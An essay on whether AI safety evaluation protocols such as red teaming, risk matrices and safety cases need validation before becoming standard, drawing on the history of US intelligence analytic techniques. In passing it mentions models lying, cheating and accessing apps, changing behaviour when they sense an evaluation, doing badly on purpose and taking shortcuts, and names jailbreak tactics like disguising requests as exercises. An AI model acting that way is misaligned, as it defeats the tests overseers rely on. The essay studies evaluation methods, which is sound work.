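# Should AI safety evaluation protocols be validated before they become standard practice?

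## Safety evaluation protocols and what it means to validate them

An AI safety evaluation protocol is a fixed procedure for gathering or weighing evidence about whether an AI system is safe. Developers of the most capable models follow such protocols when they decide whether to train, use or release a model, and some governments now require them to. Three common protocols are red teaming, risk matrices and safety cases. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately search for ways to make a system fail or to misuse it. A risk matrix is a grid that rates a risk by combining its likelihood category with its severity category. A safety case is a document that argues step by step, from test results and other evidence, that people can safely use a system for a stated purpose. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the field written with guidance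 from more than 100 experts, companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such tests.

All three protocols have face validity, meaning they look as if they should work. People paid to break a model will presumably find faults that its builders missed, and a written argument is easier to check than a hunch. But face validity is easy to achieve. After 2001, US intelligence agencies adopted a family of structured methods that had face validity but almost no evidence that they made analysts more accurate. Whether AI protocols need better evidence than face validity before they become standard practice depends on what "validated" and "standard practice" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

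### A release decision, step by step

Suppose a developer has trained a new general-purpose model and plans to sell access to it online. The company's main worry is that the model could help someone with little technical training break into a hospital's computer network. A board of five executives must decide whether to release it. (The company and its figures are inventions.)

The company starts with a red team of twelve security specialists, who have three weeks to make the model produce a working attack on a replica of a hospital network, a task its training should lead it to refuse. They disguise requests as classroom exercises and break a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. Of their 1,000 attempts, 30 succeed. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the harmful behaviour the team is seeking, is therefore 3%. The team also writes up which tricks worked.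 If every attempt had failed, the company would have had a clean result, meaning a test run in which nobody observed harmful behaviour.

The company's risk staff then place the finding on a matrix. They rate the likelihood of a successful hospital attack as "unlikely" and its impact as "high". The matrix classes that combination as "moderate", and company rules permit release at that level with extra monitoring. Real guidance contains almost the same entry. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with EU law, gives "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" as a model of how to state a risk. It also describes a numerical version, which pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

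The last document is the safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divided into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In the hospital example, the scope might be this version of the model, run for twelve months on the company's own service with account monitoring switched on. The objective is to keep the chance of the model contributing to a hospital shutdown below a limit the company has set. The argument breaks that objective into two claims, that the model seldom produces a working attack and that, when it does, monitoring catches the user before the attack goes ahead. The red team's report is evidence for the first claim, and a separate trial of the monitoring system is evidence for the second. The matrix rating summarises the remaining risk.

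Buhl and colleagues sketched their own illustrative case with a much more demanding objective: a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event killing 1,000 or more people. Their evidence also includes a report by outside red-teamers. The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers presume the system is unsafe until persuaded otherwise. The developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and the decision-makers receive both the case and the review. Companies have committed to a similar sequence. According to Bengio and colleagues, company safety frameworks commonly require tests of a model's capabilities first and then, once safeguards are in place, an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case, often with red-team findings.

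At the end of the sequence, the board's five executives have a percentage, a coloured cell and an argument from the protocols. They still have to judge from these what will happen after release.

### Does the test measure what it claims?

In measurement research, a "construct" is the attribute a score is supposed to capture, and a test has construct validity if it measures that attribute. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, applies the term to AI. The red team's construct is something like "how easily a determined outsider can get a working attack out of this model". If its graders count any reply containing computer code as a success, the 3% measures the model's willingness to write code and has little to do with the hospital.

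Inspecting a test is not enough to establish that it is valid. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the relevant kinds of evidence. The test should cover the whole construct (the property it is meant to measure), not just the parts that are easy to score. Its results should correlate with an external criterion and with other measures of the same construct, but not with unrelated properties. Safety tests can fail this last condition. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites work by Ren and colleagues showing that scores on many safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) correlate strongly with a model's general capability. A high "safety" score may therefore partly reflect how good the model is at answering questions.

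The same paper cites Salaudeen and colleagues, who argue that validity depends on the claim someone uses the score to support, and that broader claims need stronger evidence. The 3% figure supports the claim that these twelve people succeeded thirty times in these three weeks. It gives weaker support to the claim that the model is hard to misuse, and weaker still to the claim that the model is safe.

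External validity means that results also hold outside the test, in real conditions. The red team had three weeks, but outsiders will have months and will share tricks. A model may also change its behaviour when something in the input suggests an evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* treats this as a threat to external validity. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the EU. Many tests are also unlike real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed rely on single exchanges with a model, while a real misuser would carry on a conversation.

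### Do two teams reach the same answer?

Reliability is agreement between separate uses of the same protocol. To check it, the developer could hire a second red team to test the same model independently under the same instruction, then compare the two teams' rates. It could also check whether two groups of risk staff, given the same findings, choose the same cell of the matrix, or whether two reviewers of the same safety case agree.

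Reproducibility is a narrower kind of consistency that is easily mistaken for this one. The European Commission's code requires evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. An automated test can fully meet that standard, while two human teams who devise their own attacks may reach very different findings. Researchers often fail to examine even the narrower kind. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Without these, readers have little basis for judging whether a gap between two models is more than noise.

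Reliability is necessary, but a test can be consistently wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still miss much of what it is supposed to cover. For example, two red teams that know only English-language attacks will tend to agree with each other, but both will miss attacks that work in other languages.

### Do its users judge better?

Outcome validation is evidence that people who use a protocol judge or decide better than people who do not. The comparison with non-users is necessary because a board that follows the protocol and reaches the right decision might have reached it without the protocol.

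Judgment accuracy is how close a stated probability or rating comes to the correct answer or the later outcome. Calibration is narrower. It is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, two reviewers might each assess the same twenty models, two of which later contribute to a serious incident. The first reviewer gives every model a 10% chance of an incident. This reviewer is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the models had incidents, but the forecasts don't help a board decide which models to hold back. The second reviewer gives the two bad models an 80% chance and the other eighteen 2% each. The second reviewer is far more accurate, but less well calibrated, because the events given an 80% chance happened every time.

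Much less information is available on this question. Bengio and colleagues stated in February 2026 that no established mechanism exists for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives detailed advice on choosing, running and debugging automated tests, but its guidance excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results, which is the stage that involves the executives.

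### How a sound measurement can mislead a board

Suppose the hospital red team's protocol has construct validity, reliability and external validity. The team's graders count an attack only if it works on the replica network. A second team, working separately, gets a rate of 3.2%. After release, outsiders' attacks on the model also succeed about 3% of the time.

Before release, the board has to estimate the chance that someone outside the company will extract a working attack within a month. Its members see "3%", think of it as a small number, and settle on 5%. But the 3% is a rate per attempt. If attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97ⁿ. That comes to 26% for ten attempts and 95% for a hundred, and a popular service could see a hundred attempts in an afternoon. (Real attempts are not independent, because attackers copy what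 works, but that hardly rescues the 5%.)

A second board has the same general knowledge but no red-team report. Its members recall that outsiders broke each of the company's last five models within weeks, so they estimate 90%, which is much closer. One release proves little, but if the pattern held over many, the protocol would fail outcome validation. Checking the test itself would not reveal why, because the fault lies in what the first board concludes from the figure in its report. The example shows that this mistake is possible, but not how often real boards make it.

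A less dramatic failure seems at least as likely. The first board also says 90%, because it already knew the history, and the three weeks of testing change nobody's estimate. The protocol may still be worth having for other reasons, such as finding faults to repair, but it has not improved the judgment about release.

Conversely, a rough protocol whose results vary from 1% to 6% depending on who runs it might still help a board that would otherwise have guessed. Poor reliability limits how much a protocol can help, but does not determine whether users end up better off than non-users. Evidence on the first two questions, favourable or not, therefore cannot replace evidence on the third.

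### Three meanings of "standard practice"

A protocol can be standard because companies habitually use it, even though they are free to stop at any time. Publishing test results in a "system card", a document that accompanies a new model, is voluntary in this way, and Bengio and colleagues call it common practice. In 2025, twelve companies set out or revised their plans for managing severe risks in frameworks that were also mostly voluntary.

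Published best practice is a method that an organization other than a single company has written down and recommended. The guidance is voluntary and new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The term "best practice" can also suggest more proof than it requires. The European Commission's code defines it as whatever is "accepted amongst providers" of the most advanced models as the best way to assess and reduce risk, so agreement among developers is enough, even if no one has tested the method.

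The third meaning is a legal duty. The EU AI Act's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing (red teaming). The duty has applied since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, and the EU's postponement of its separate rules for high-risk systems did not change that date, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

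Industry practices can become law quite quickly. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) states that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice. It requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and comply with it. Each framework must describe how the developer approaches "industry-consensus best practices", so practices the industry agrees on gain some legal weight.

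The three protocols are at different stages of becoming standard practice. Red teaming is a legal duty in the EU. The voluntary code permits several formats for presenting risk, such as risk matrices, single scores and probability distributions. Article 55 of the Act, which sets out the duties above, does not mention safety cases. However, developers who sign the code must write a detailed justification of why a model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which together make up most of a safety case. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed.

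The code touches on outcome validation in one line, which says that developers setting a safety margin should allow for the limits of their risk assessments, such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". To do that, a developer would need a record of what its earlier assessments predicted and what then happened. Any such evidence on red teaming will come after the EU's requirement to do it, but there is still time to collect evidence on risk matrices and safety cases before any requirement to use them.

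## The case for testing first, and the intelligence precedent

US intelligence agencies once had a similar chance to collect evidence early. Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step methods meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. In the late 1990s analysts could choose whether to use them, so it was a good time to compare those who did with those who didn't. Instead, the agencies built the techniques into routine training, and outside researchers did most of the testing later.

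David Mandel of Defence Research and Development Canada, a government laboratory, and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania are psychologists who study judgment. They argue that most ideas that seem good fail when someone tests them properly, including the ideas of thoughtful people with long experience. An agency that adopts a method because it seems sensible is therefore likely to choose one that doesn't work. Mandel and Tetlock want agencies to run experiments on new methods, try the most promising ones in real offices, and act on the results.

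### How an optional method became official practice

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, published *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* in 1999. He drew on laboratory research into how people misjudge evidence, such as by noticing whatever supports a belief they already hold. He also had in mind the case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who had defected to the United States. A string of suspicious events seemed to show that Nosenko was a Soviet plant, but Heuer concluded that American intelligence had made too little effort to consider other explanations.

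His best-known remedy is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which scores each item of evidence against each rival hypothesis. Suppose satellite photographs show a country moving troops towards a neighbour's border. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations (an exercise, a bluff, an invasion) across the top and the evidence down the side, then marks how consistent each item is with each explanation. The troop movement fits all three, so it does not help the analyst choose between them. Field hospitals stocked with blood fit an exercise badly. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

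Methods like this then became a matter of policy because the agencies did not stop the attacks of 11 September 2001 and greatly overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 invasion. Peter Mattis's *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis*, published in War on the Rocks, traces the effort to remake analytic methods to these two failures.

The U.S. Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* in December of that year. Its two sections on the quality of analysis stop short of making structured techniques compulsory, although later writers often describe it as the law that did so, including Mandel and Tetlock, and Stephen Coulthart in the dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. Section 1017 requires the Director of National Intelligence to set up a process to ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" of the information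 and conclusions in their reports, but only "as appropriate". The section gives "red-team analysis" as the common name for this, which in intelligence work means challenging a report's conclusions, whereas an AI red team attacks a system.

Section 1019 requires regular reviews of finished reports. Reviewers should check whether a report drew on all available sources, described their reliability, expressed its uncertainty properly, separated evidence from assumptions and, where appropriate, included alternatives. The section does not require them to check whether past judgments turned out to be right. The Director also had to report to Congress on how agencies were implementing section 1017, but not on whether alternative analysis helped. Neither section mentions ACH or structured techniques in general, so Congress left the agencies to choose their methods.

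The Director's office, ODNI, set out its own rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in June 2007 and replaced in January 2015. Under the later version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts "must employ reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". Mandel and Tetlock take this to mean structured techniques, and many agencies evidently do too, but the directive never names those techniques. Unlike the Act's list for reviewers, it does name accuracy as a standard.

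Between the two versions, in March 2009, the US government published *A Tradecraft Primer*, an unclassified guide to the techniques. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND Corporation study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes the guide's three families of techniques. Diagnostic techniques expose assumptions and arguments, contrarian ones challenge current thinking, and imaginative ones generate new perspectives and scenarios. By 2014 the Defense Intelligence Agency was training all its new analysts in four techniques, and Marine Corps intelligence, working with RAND, had developed 28 structured methods for the battlefield.

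Other countries followed. Britain made similar reforms after the 2004 Butler review of its intelligence on Iraqi weapons. Mattis describes improving tradecraft as an industry with customers from Ottawa and Canberra to Bucharest. In Australia, the director of the National Intelligence Academy has recommended structured techniques to public servants, through the APS Academy, as a way to slow down their thinking. At the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020), experts compared how US agencies, companies and members of the Five Eyes alliance apply standards like those in Directive 203.

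The system is still in place. A U.S. Code provision of December 2022, which Congress amended in December 2025, deals with annual training in the analytic standards. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes a larger role for forecasting and argues for aligning it with structured techniques. The system's survival alone does not prove lock-in, the tendency of an adopted protocol to stay in use whatever later evidence shows. A method can also last because it works, so someone has to measure whether it works to tell which explanation applies.

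### What reviewers found when they looked

In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed what behavioural science could offer intelligence analysis. It praised Heuer for getting research-based methods accepted at all. But in the review's closing chapter, *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the committee observed that the agencies had never systematically evaluated the techniques. There were theoretical reasons to expect the techniques both to improve analysis and to interfere with it. Without tests, the committee could only speculate about which effect would dominate, and when.

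The committee recommended that the agencies adopt scientifically validated methods and evaluate the performance of every method they used. In each report, analysts would state which method they had followed and give numerical probabilities for the events they forecast. A database would then let the agencies compare the methods' results. The committee also proposed an "Analytical Olympics", in which analysts and methods would compete to give the best-calibrated probabilities.

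RAND's study was a first attempt at a smaller kind of evaluation. Artner and colleagues, who published it in January 2017, wanted to show how a review of finished reports might work and did not claim to settle whether the techniques were any good. They read 63 products in three batches. The first was 29 long CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014, of which six made explicit use of structured techniques. The second was 14 products of the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, and four of these used or mentioned them. In the last batch, a random sample of 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four subjects, eight showed signs of a technique. That makes 18 of the 63, or 29%, about a decade after the reforms began. (Analysts may have used some techniques without mentioning them, though the reviewers thought this unlikely for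 most of the CIA assessments.)

The papers that used techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while those without them tended to assume that current trends would continue. A policymaker might well prefer the wider range. But the most common technique in the sample was writing alternative scenarios, so papers built on it would naturally contain more alternatives. Artner and colleagues did not examine accuracy, and they could not separate the effect of a technique from that of the people who chose to use it. A team that is already curious about other outcomes may be more likely to write scenarios.

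The study found that most agencies did not track which reports used the techniques, and that official quality reviews did not try to measure accuracy. ODNI's directive made accuracy a standard, but the agencies were not collecting the data to show whether structured techniques helped analysts meet it. Artner and colleagues suggested larger reviews and controlled experiments that would compare analysts using a technique with analysts working without it. Artner said in 2022 that the intelligence community had not funded a continuation.

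Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one agency, and one in three said they never used the techniques. He found no statistically significant relation between time pressure and use, although many of the people RAND interviewed complained that the techniques were too slow for urgent work. Use was related to training and, more weakly, to how valuable analysts thought the techniques were. Cramér's V, which measures association on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.41 for training and 0.23 for perceived value.

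A survey of this size at a single agency cannot establish causation. Still, if training does drive use, wide use of a technique mostly shows that an agency taught it. Artner and colleagues noted that the agencies' heavy investment in the techniques suggests a generally good experience with them, but Coulthart's result gives some reason to be careful with that inference. Coulthart also reviewed earlier research in the dissertation and judged the evidence for three of the techniques, including ACH, to be moderate to strong, though later experiments on ACH would support a less favourable verdict.

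### Why looking right is weak evidence

Heuer knew that people wanted ACH tested but doubted that it was necessary. In an online discussion among intelligence teachers in August 2010, he asked whether common sense was not enough to show that starting with several hypotheses is better than starting with one. He wrote that if an experiment did not reproduce exactly how the agencies use ACH, he would be inclined to "ignore it and stick with my common sense judgment". Mandel and Tetlock find this ironic, since Heuer had spent years warning analysts against trusting what seemed obvious to them. They do not think he was unusually stubborn, because people generally see bias in others more readily than in themselves, and the designer of a method is badly placed to notice its faults.

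Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson made a more careful version of the argument, which Artner and colleagues quote. They held that a technique has face validity if it targets a proven weakness in human thinking and appears to succeed. But a technique can appear to succeed without improving the answer. An analyst who fills in an ACH table will nearly always feel more thorough afterwards, and in most cases nobody finds out for years whether the answer was any better.

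Mandel and Tetlock think the common claim that an imperfect technique must be better than nothing is probably wrong. Without a structured technique, an experienced analyst would usually still think about the problem in some other way, often deliberately. A technique can interrupt good reasoning or use up hours the analyst would have spent reading. It can also make analysts and their managers surer of a conclusion than the evidence warrants, because the conclusion came from an official procedure. Whether any of this happens needs to be measured rather than assumed.

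Mandel and Tetlock also object to how the techniques treat bias, as they did in an earlier paper with Welton Chang and Elissabeth Berdini. Agencies warn analysts against overconfidence as if analysts were never underconfident. Suppose that when a group of analysts say an event is 70% likely, it happens 80% of the time. These analysts are underconfident, and a course on the dangers of overconfidence might lead them to say 60%, which is less accurate and less useful to the reader. Mandel and Alan Barnes did find underconfidence in their studies of real intelligence forecasts. An agency therefore needs to know which way its analysts err, and by how much, before it tries to correct them.

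Their other complaint is about noise, meaning unsystematic variation between people who judge the same evidence. ACH's central instruction is to rate how "consistent" each item of evidence is with each hypothesis. Although the method looks standardized, analysts can read "consistent" in several ways, so two who follow it and agree on every fact can put opposite marks in the same cell. In the field hospital example, suppose (with invented numbers) that 2% of troop movements like this one lead to invasion, and that field hospitals appear in 90% of those that do and 10% of those that don't. One analyst asks how likely hospitals would be if an invasion were coming, gets 90%, and marks "consistent". Another asks how likely an invasion is, given the hospitals. By Bayes' rule that is 0.02 × 0.9 divided by (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 16%, so the second analyst marks "inconsistent".

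A simple test can expose this kind of problem. In 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility", and a policymaker asked Sherman Kent, one of the founders of modern intelligence analysis, what that meant. Kent asked the colleagues who had worked on such estimates with him, and found that they had agreed on the wording but took it to mean probabilities ranging from 20% to 80%. Directive 203 now assigns probability ranges to such terms, so that "likely" means 55–80%.

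Mandel and Tetlock argue that many agencies adopted the techniques, despite thin evidence, because respected professionals in the most powerful agency endorsed them and other agencies did not want to fall behind what now counted as best practice. Sociologists call this institutional isomorphism, the tendency of organizations to grow alike by copying one another. Agencies that share intelligence also have a practical reason to use compatible methods, and after a public failure, training lets an agency show that it takes rigour seriously. These motives apply whether or not the techniques work, so when other agencies copy the first, their adoption adds hardly any evidence that the techniques work.

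All this makes a strong case for testing, but testing *before* adoption needs a further argument. Mandel and Tetlock point out that a multi-million-dollar research programme pays for itself if it slightly lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar mistake. A $10 million programme would need to lower that chance by only one in 100,000. But this calculation justifies the research whether or not the agencies keep using the techniques in the meantime. The argument for waiting depends on how hard it is to abandon a method once careers, courses and official standards are based on it.

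In medicine, right-heart catheterization, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart to monitor very ill patients, was already standard when researchers evaluated it rigorously and found that it raised death rates. The National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011), another chapter of the same review, lists it among several practices that people followed for years before testing revealed their shortcomings. Nobody has shown that structured techniques did comparable damage. The objection to them, on this evidence, is that the agencies could not have known whether they did.

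### The defenders' reply

Many supporters of the techniques say that critics judge them by the wrong standard, because their main purpose is to make reasoning visible. If analysts lay out their hypotheses and assumptions, a colleague can find the weak step and a reader can see what would change the conclusion. Heuer and Pherson made a related point about scenarios, which had made predictions worse in some experiments. They replied that the agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several possible futures, not to predict which one will happen.

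Gustafson gives the most persuasive version of the reply in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*. Even if the gains in accuracy are modest or depend on the setting, the discipline lowers the risk of a catastrophic misjudgment, and a structured assessment leaves a record that others can review as events unfold. Reviewers can then give analysts feedback, which is one of the few things known to improve accuracy. So a technique that does little to improve judgments now might still help the agency judge better in later years.

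This is a serious answer that changes what a test should look for, but a test is still needed. Researchers could test whether a written structure helps a second reader catch mistakes by giving two groups the same flawed analysis, one with the structure and one without. The small amount of evidence from real reports is mixed. Artner and colleagues judged that the techniques generally made a paper's logic easier to follow, but they also found that most of the scenario papers in the random sample did not explain how the scenarios were developed. Such papers record the result of the exercise and omit the reasoning a reviewer would want to check. Gustafson's claim about catastrophic misjudgments is also about outcomes, and it is particularly hard to verify because such misjudgments are rare.

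The agencies had reasons beyond transparency for adopting the techniques. ODNI's directive requires methods that "mitigate bias", and bias ultimately matters because it makes judgments wrong. Even if supporters now defend the techniques on grounds of transparency, the official reason for requiring them still needs evidence that they reduce bias.

The defenders have a stronger argument about the experiments. Most of the early ones tested individuals working alone, often people who were not analysts, while the techniques are partly meant for groups of colleagues who disagree. Results from one setting may not carry over to the other. But only the agencies can supply real analysts, teams and questions. If critics' results count only when they reproduce those conditions exactly, and the agencies do not fund the work, then no result can count against the techniques.

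Mattis raises a different doubt, which applies to both sides. Better analysis does not help a decision-maker who ignores it. Senior policymakers often know more about a subject than the junior analyst who wrote the report, and they trust people they have worked with over anonymous documents. An experiment that measured only the analyst's accuracy could therefore show a large improvement even if decisions did not change.

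### How far the precedent applies to AI

None of these reviewers and critics was writing about AI, so the comparison is an inference from the history. Parts of the comparison seem close.

In both fields, people turned to protocols out of alarm. The intelligence reforms followed two failures, whereas much of the concern about AI is over disasters that have not happened. In either case, people feel pressure to be seen doing something, and a protocol with face validity is the easiest thing to adopt. The legal requirements look similar too. Congress required alternative analysis "as appropriate", and the agencies filled in the details with the methods they had. The EU AI Act's "state of the art" requirement likewise leaves developers and regulators to choose the protocols. People can thus end up using a specific method to meet a general duty without anyone having decided that the method works.

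Imitation is at least as strong in AI, where the European code and California's law both treat agreement among developers as a sign of good practice. If every developer has copied the first one to publish a safety framework, their agreement shows only that the first was influential.

Scarce feedback may be the most important similarity. People learn to judge well when they get prompt, unambiguous results, as the National Research Council explained, which is why weather forecasters and expert bridge players tend to be well calibrated. A board that decides whether to release an AI model gets almost no such feedback about severe harm. Suppose a company releases 20 models, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of no disaster is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If the risk per model were only 0.1%, the chance of no disaster would be 98%. Because a record without disasters is likely in both cases,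 the board can learn little from it about whether its protocol understates the risk tenfold. Warnings are just as hard to check, because an intelligence warning may prompt action that prevents the predicted attack, and when a company withholds a model, nobody finds out whether the fears about it were justified.

Developers can check predictions about milder harms sooner, because outsiders often break a new model's safeguards within weeks. A developer can then compare those failures with what its red team predicted. Most intelligence analysts wait much longer for feedback, though this feedback tests only part of what a safety assessment covers.

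The biggest difference is that evaluators can test the same AI system repeatedly. Nobody can now give the Iraq evidence from 2002 to a second set of analysts who don't know the outcome. An AI developer, however, can give identical copies of a model to ten red teams. It can also train a known fault into one copy, leave another clean, and see which teams can tell them apart. Because the developer planted the fault, it knows the correct answer from the start and doesn't have to wait for later events to reveal it. Heuer's doubt about whether a good test was feasible was reasonable for intelligence work in 2010, but it gives an AI developer a much weaker reason not to test.

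Rerunning a model still does not show what its users will do, and the executives who read the results are no easier to study than intelligence analysts were. AI models also change faster than the mental habits that Heuer wanted to correct. Those habits were much the same in 2015 as in 1999, so even a slow study of ACH would have stayed useful, whereas a two-year trial of a red-team protocol might end with solid results about models that nobody uses any more.

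## The case for adopting protocols now and improving them in use

Two years is a long time in an industry that releases new models within weeks of one another. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two related models in September 2026 and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). If a developer refused to use a red-team protocol until a long trial had validated it, the developer would have to release many models without one or stop releasing models. Companies and government institutes have mostly chosen to adopt the protocols they have and improve them as they use them. There are good arguments for this, and some hold even if the protocols don't make anyone's judgment more accurate.

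### How far adoption had gone by December 2026

Much of the published guidance covers automated tests, in which software puts questions to a model and grades the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science used NIST's document on these tests, AI 800-2, as a starting point and completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The network wrote for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It recommends one kind of validation: when software grades the answers, evaluators should compare a representative sample of its grades with human judgments.

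Companies have also published guidance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) covers tests of safeguards as well as capabilities. OpenAI wants every report to state the claim being tested and the evidence that the result is valid. For example, evaluators should check whether the model had seen the questions before, refused to answer them, scored points through a shortcut or did badly on purpose. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) is a guide to designing, running and reporting tests of how a model behaves when its answer could lead to harm. Anthropic warns that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it", and it uses these tests to help decide whether a model is ready to release.

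Some of this advice may become formal standards. OpenAI hopes its playbook will inform national and international ones. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) describes a plan to work with developers on best practice that could later inform technical standards, although the institute does not aim to impose requirements. The EU's code of practice is closer to law. It requires evaluations to show internal validity (the result reflects the thing tested and not a flaw in the set-up), external validity and reproducibility.

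California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by early December 2026, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

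Most of these requirements address the quality of the test but barely address the decisions people make with it. The hospital red team's 3% figure could meet all three of the EU code's requirements and still mislead the board. OpenAI comes closer to addressing the board's problem, because it wants reports detailed enough for decision-makers to understand which claims a test supports. But its playbook does not recommend checking whether they understand, or whether they make better decisions than people who never saw the report. The International Network's document covers neither red teaming nor the interpretation of results, and Transformer describes the American proposals as granting powers to test and block models. The EU code's line about the historical accuracy of earlier assessments is still the closest to a request for outcome validation.

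It is defensible to check that a protocol measures accurately before studying whether it leads to better decisions. A clinic would likewise check that its thermometers read correctly before studying whether they help doctors treat fevers.

### Developers have to decide anyway

A company with a finished model has to decide whether to release it. If it rejects a protocol as unproven, it will probably rely on a discussion among executives, which nobody has validated either.

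Mandel and Tetlock's warning that an untested technique can be worse than nothing still applies, but they were thinking of professional analysts, who would usually have reasoned carefully anyway and had less stake in the answer. Executives on a release board have a financial reason to favor a launch. If they agreed on a procedure and a limit months earlier, they may find it harder to talk themselves into a release. This is a plausible argument rather than a finding, but it suggests that having no protocol may be worse in AI than having no formal technique was in intelligence work.

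Red teaming also has a use that does not depend on anyone's judgment about release. If twelve specialists find a way to get a working attack out of a model, the developer can block that route before outsiders discover it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the AI Security Institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Developers made their models safer each time they fixed one.

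This is a good argument for using red teaming to find and repair faults, but it does not justify treating a clean result as evidence that few faults remain. A company that starts red teaming to make repairs can easily come to use it for reassurance.

### A common procedure makes results comparable

Nobody can learn which protocols work if evaluators all use different methods and report them differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that public reports on outside audits vary substantially in template, substance and style. System cards often mention outside evaluators but give little detail about their methods.

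Differences in method can have large effects on evaluation results. OpenAI's playbook cites an AI Security Institute test of models' ability to attack computer networks. When the evaluators raised the budget for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the larger budget.

The playbook's other example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from shortcuts, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. So two honest evaluators could report figures for the same model that differ by a factor of two, and a reader who did not know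 their methods could not tell why.

METR also showed how to improve a protocol while keeping results comparable. When it added tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models with the new setup.

This argument supports less than it first seems to, because a researcher can give ten red teams identical instructions for an experiment without making those instructions an industry standard. A shared standard matters mainly for learning from real releases, because researchers can pool results from different companies only if the companies recorded the same things.

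If every developer adopts the same protocol at once, researchers lose the non-users they need for outcome validation. Companies could avoid this by adopting the protocol at different times.

### Disclosure, accountability and leverage

Protocols may be worth having even if they don't make judgments more accurate, partly because published test results give critics something to dispute, which a company's bare claim that its model is safe does not. For example, the forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually fail to explain why their results, which often show strong performance, mean that the models are not too dangerous. An outsider could hardly have made that criticism without the published reports.

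Accountability is harder to achieve, because developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this evidence could help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to show the evidence to outside evaluators and let them share their conclusions. By October 2026 it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

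A lot then depends on the terms of publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out several options. Under one, evaluators would disclose which developer they had reviewed, why and when, but none of their findings. The paper also describes stricter terms that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. Under these, a developer could remove security-sensitive or commercially sensitive material, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

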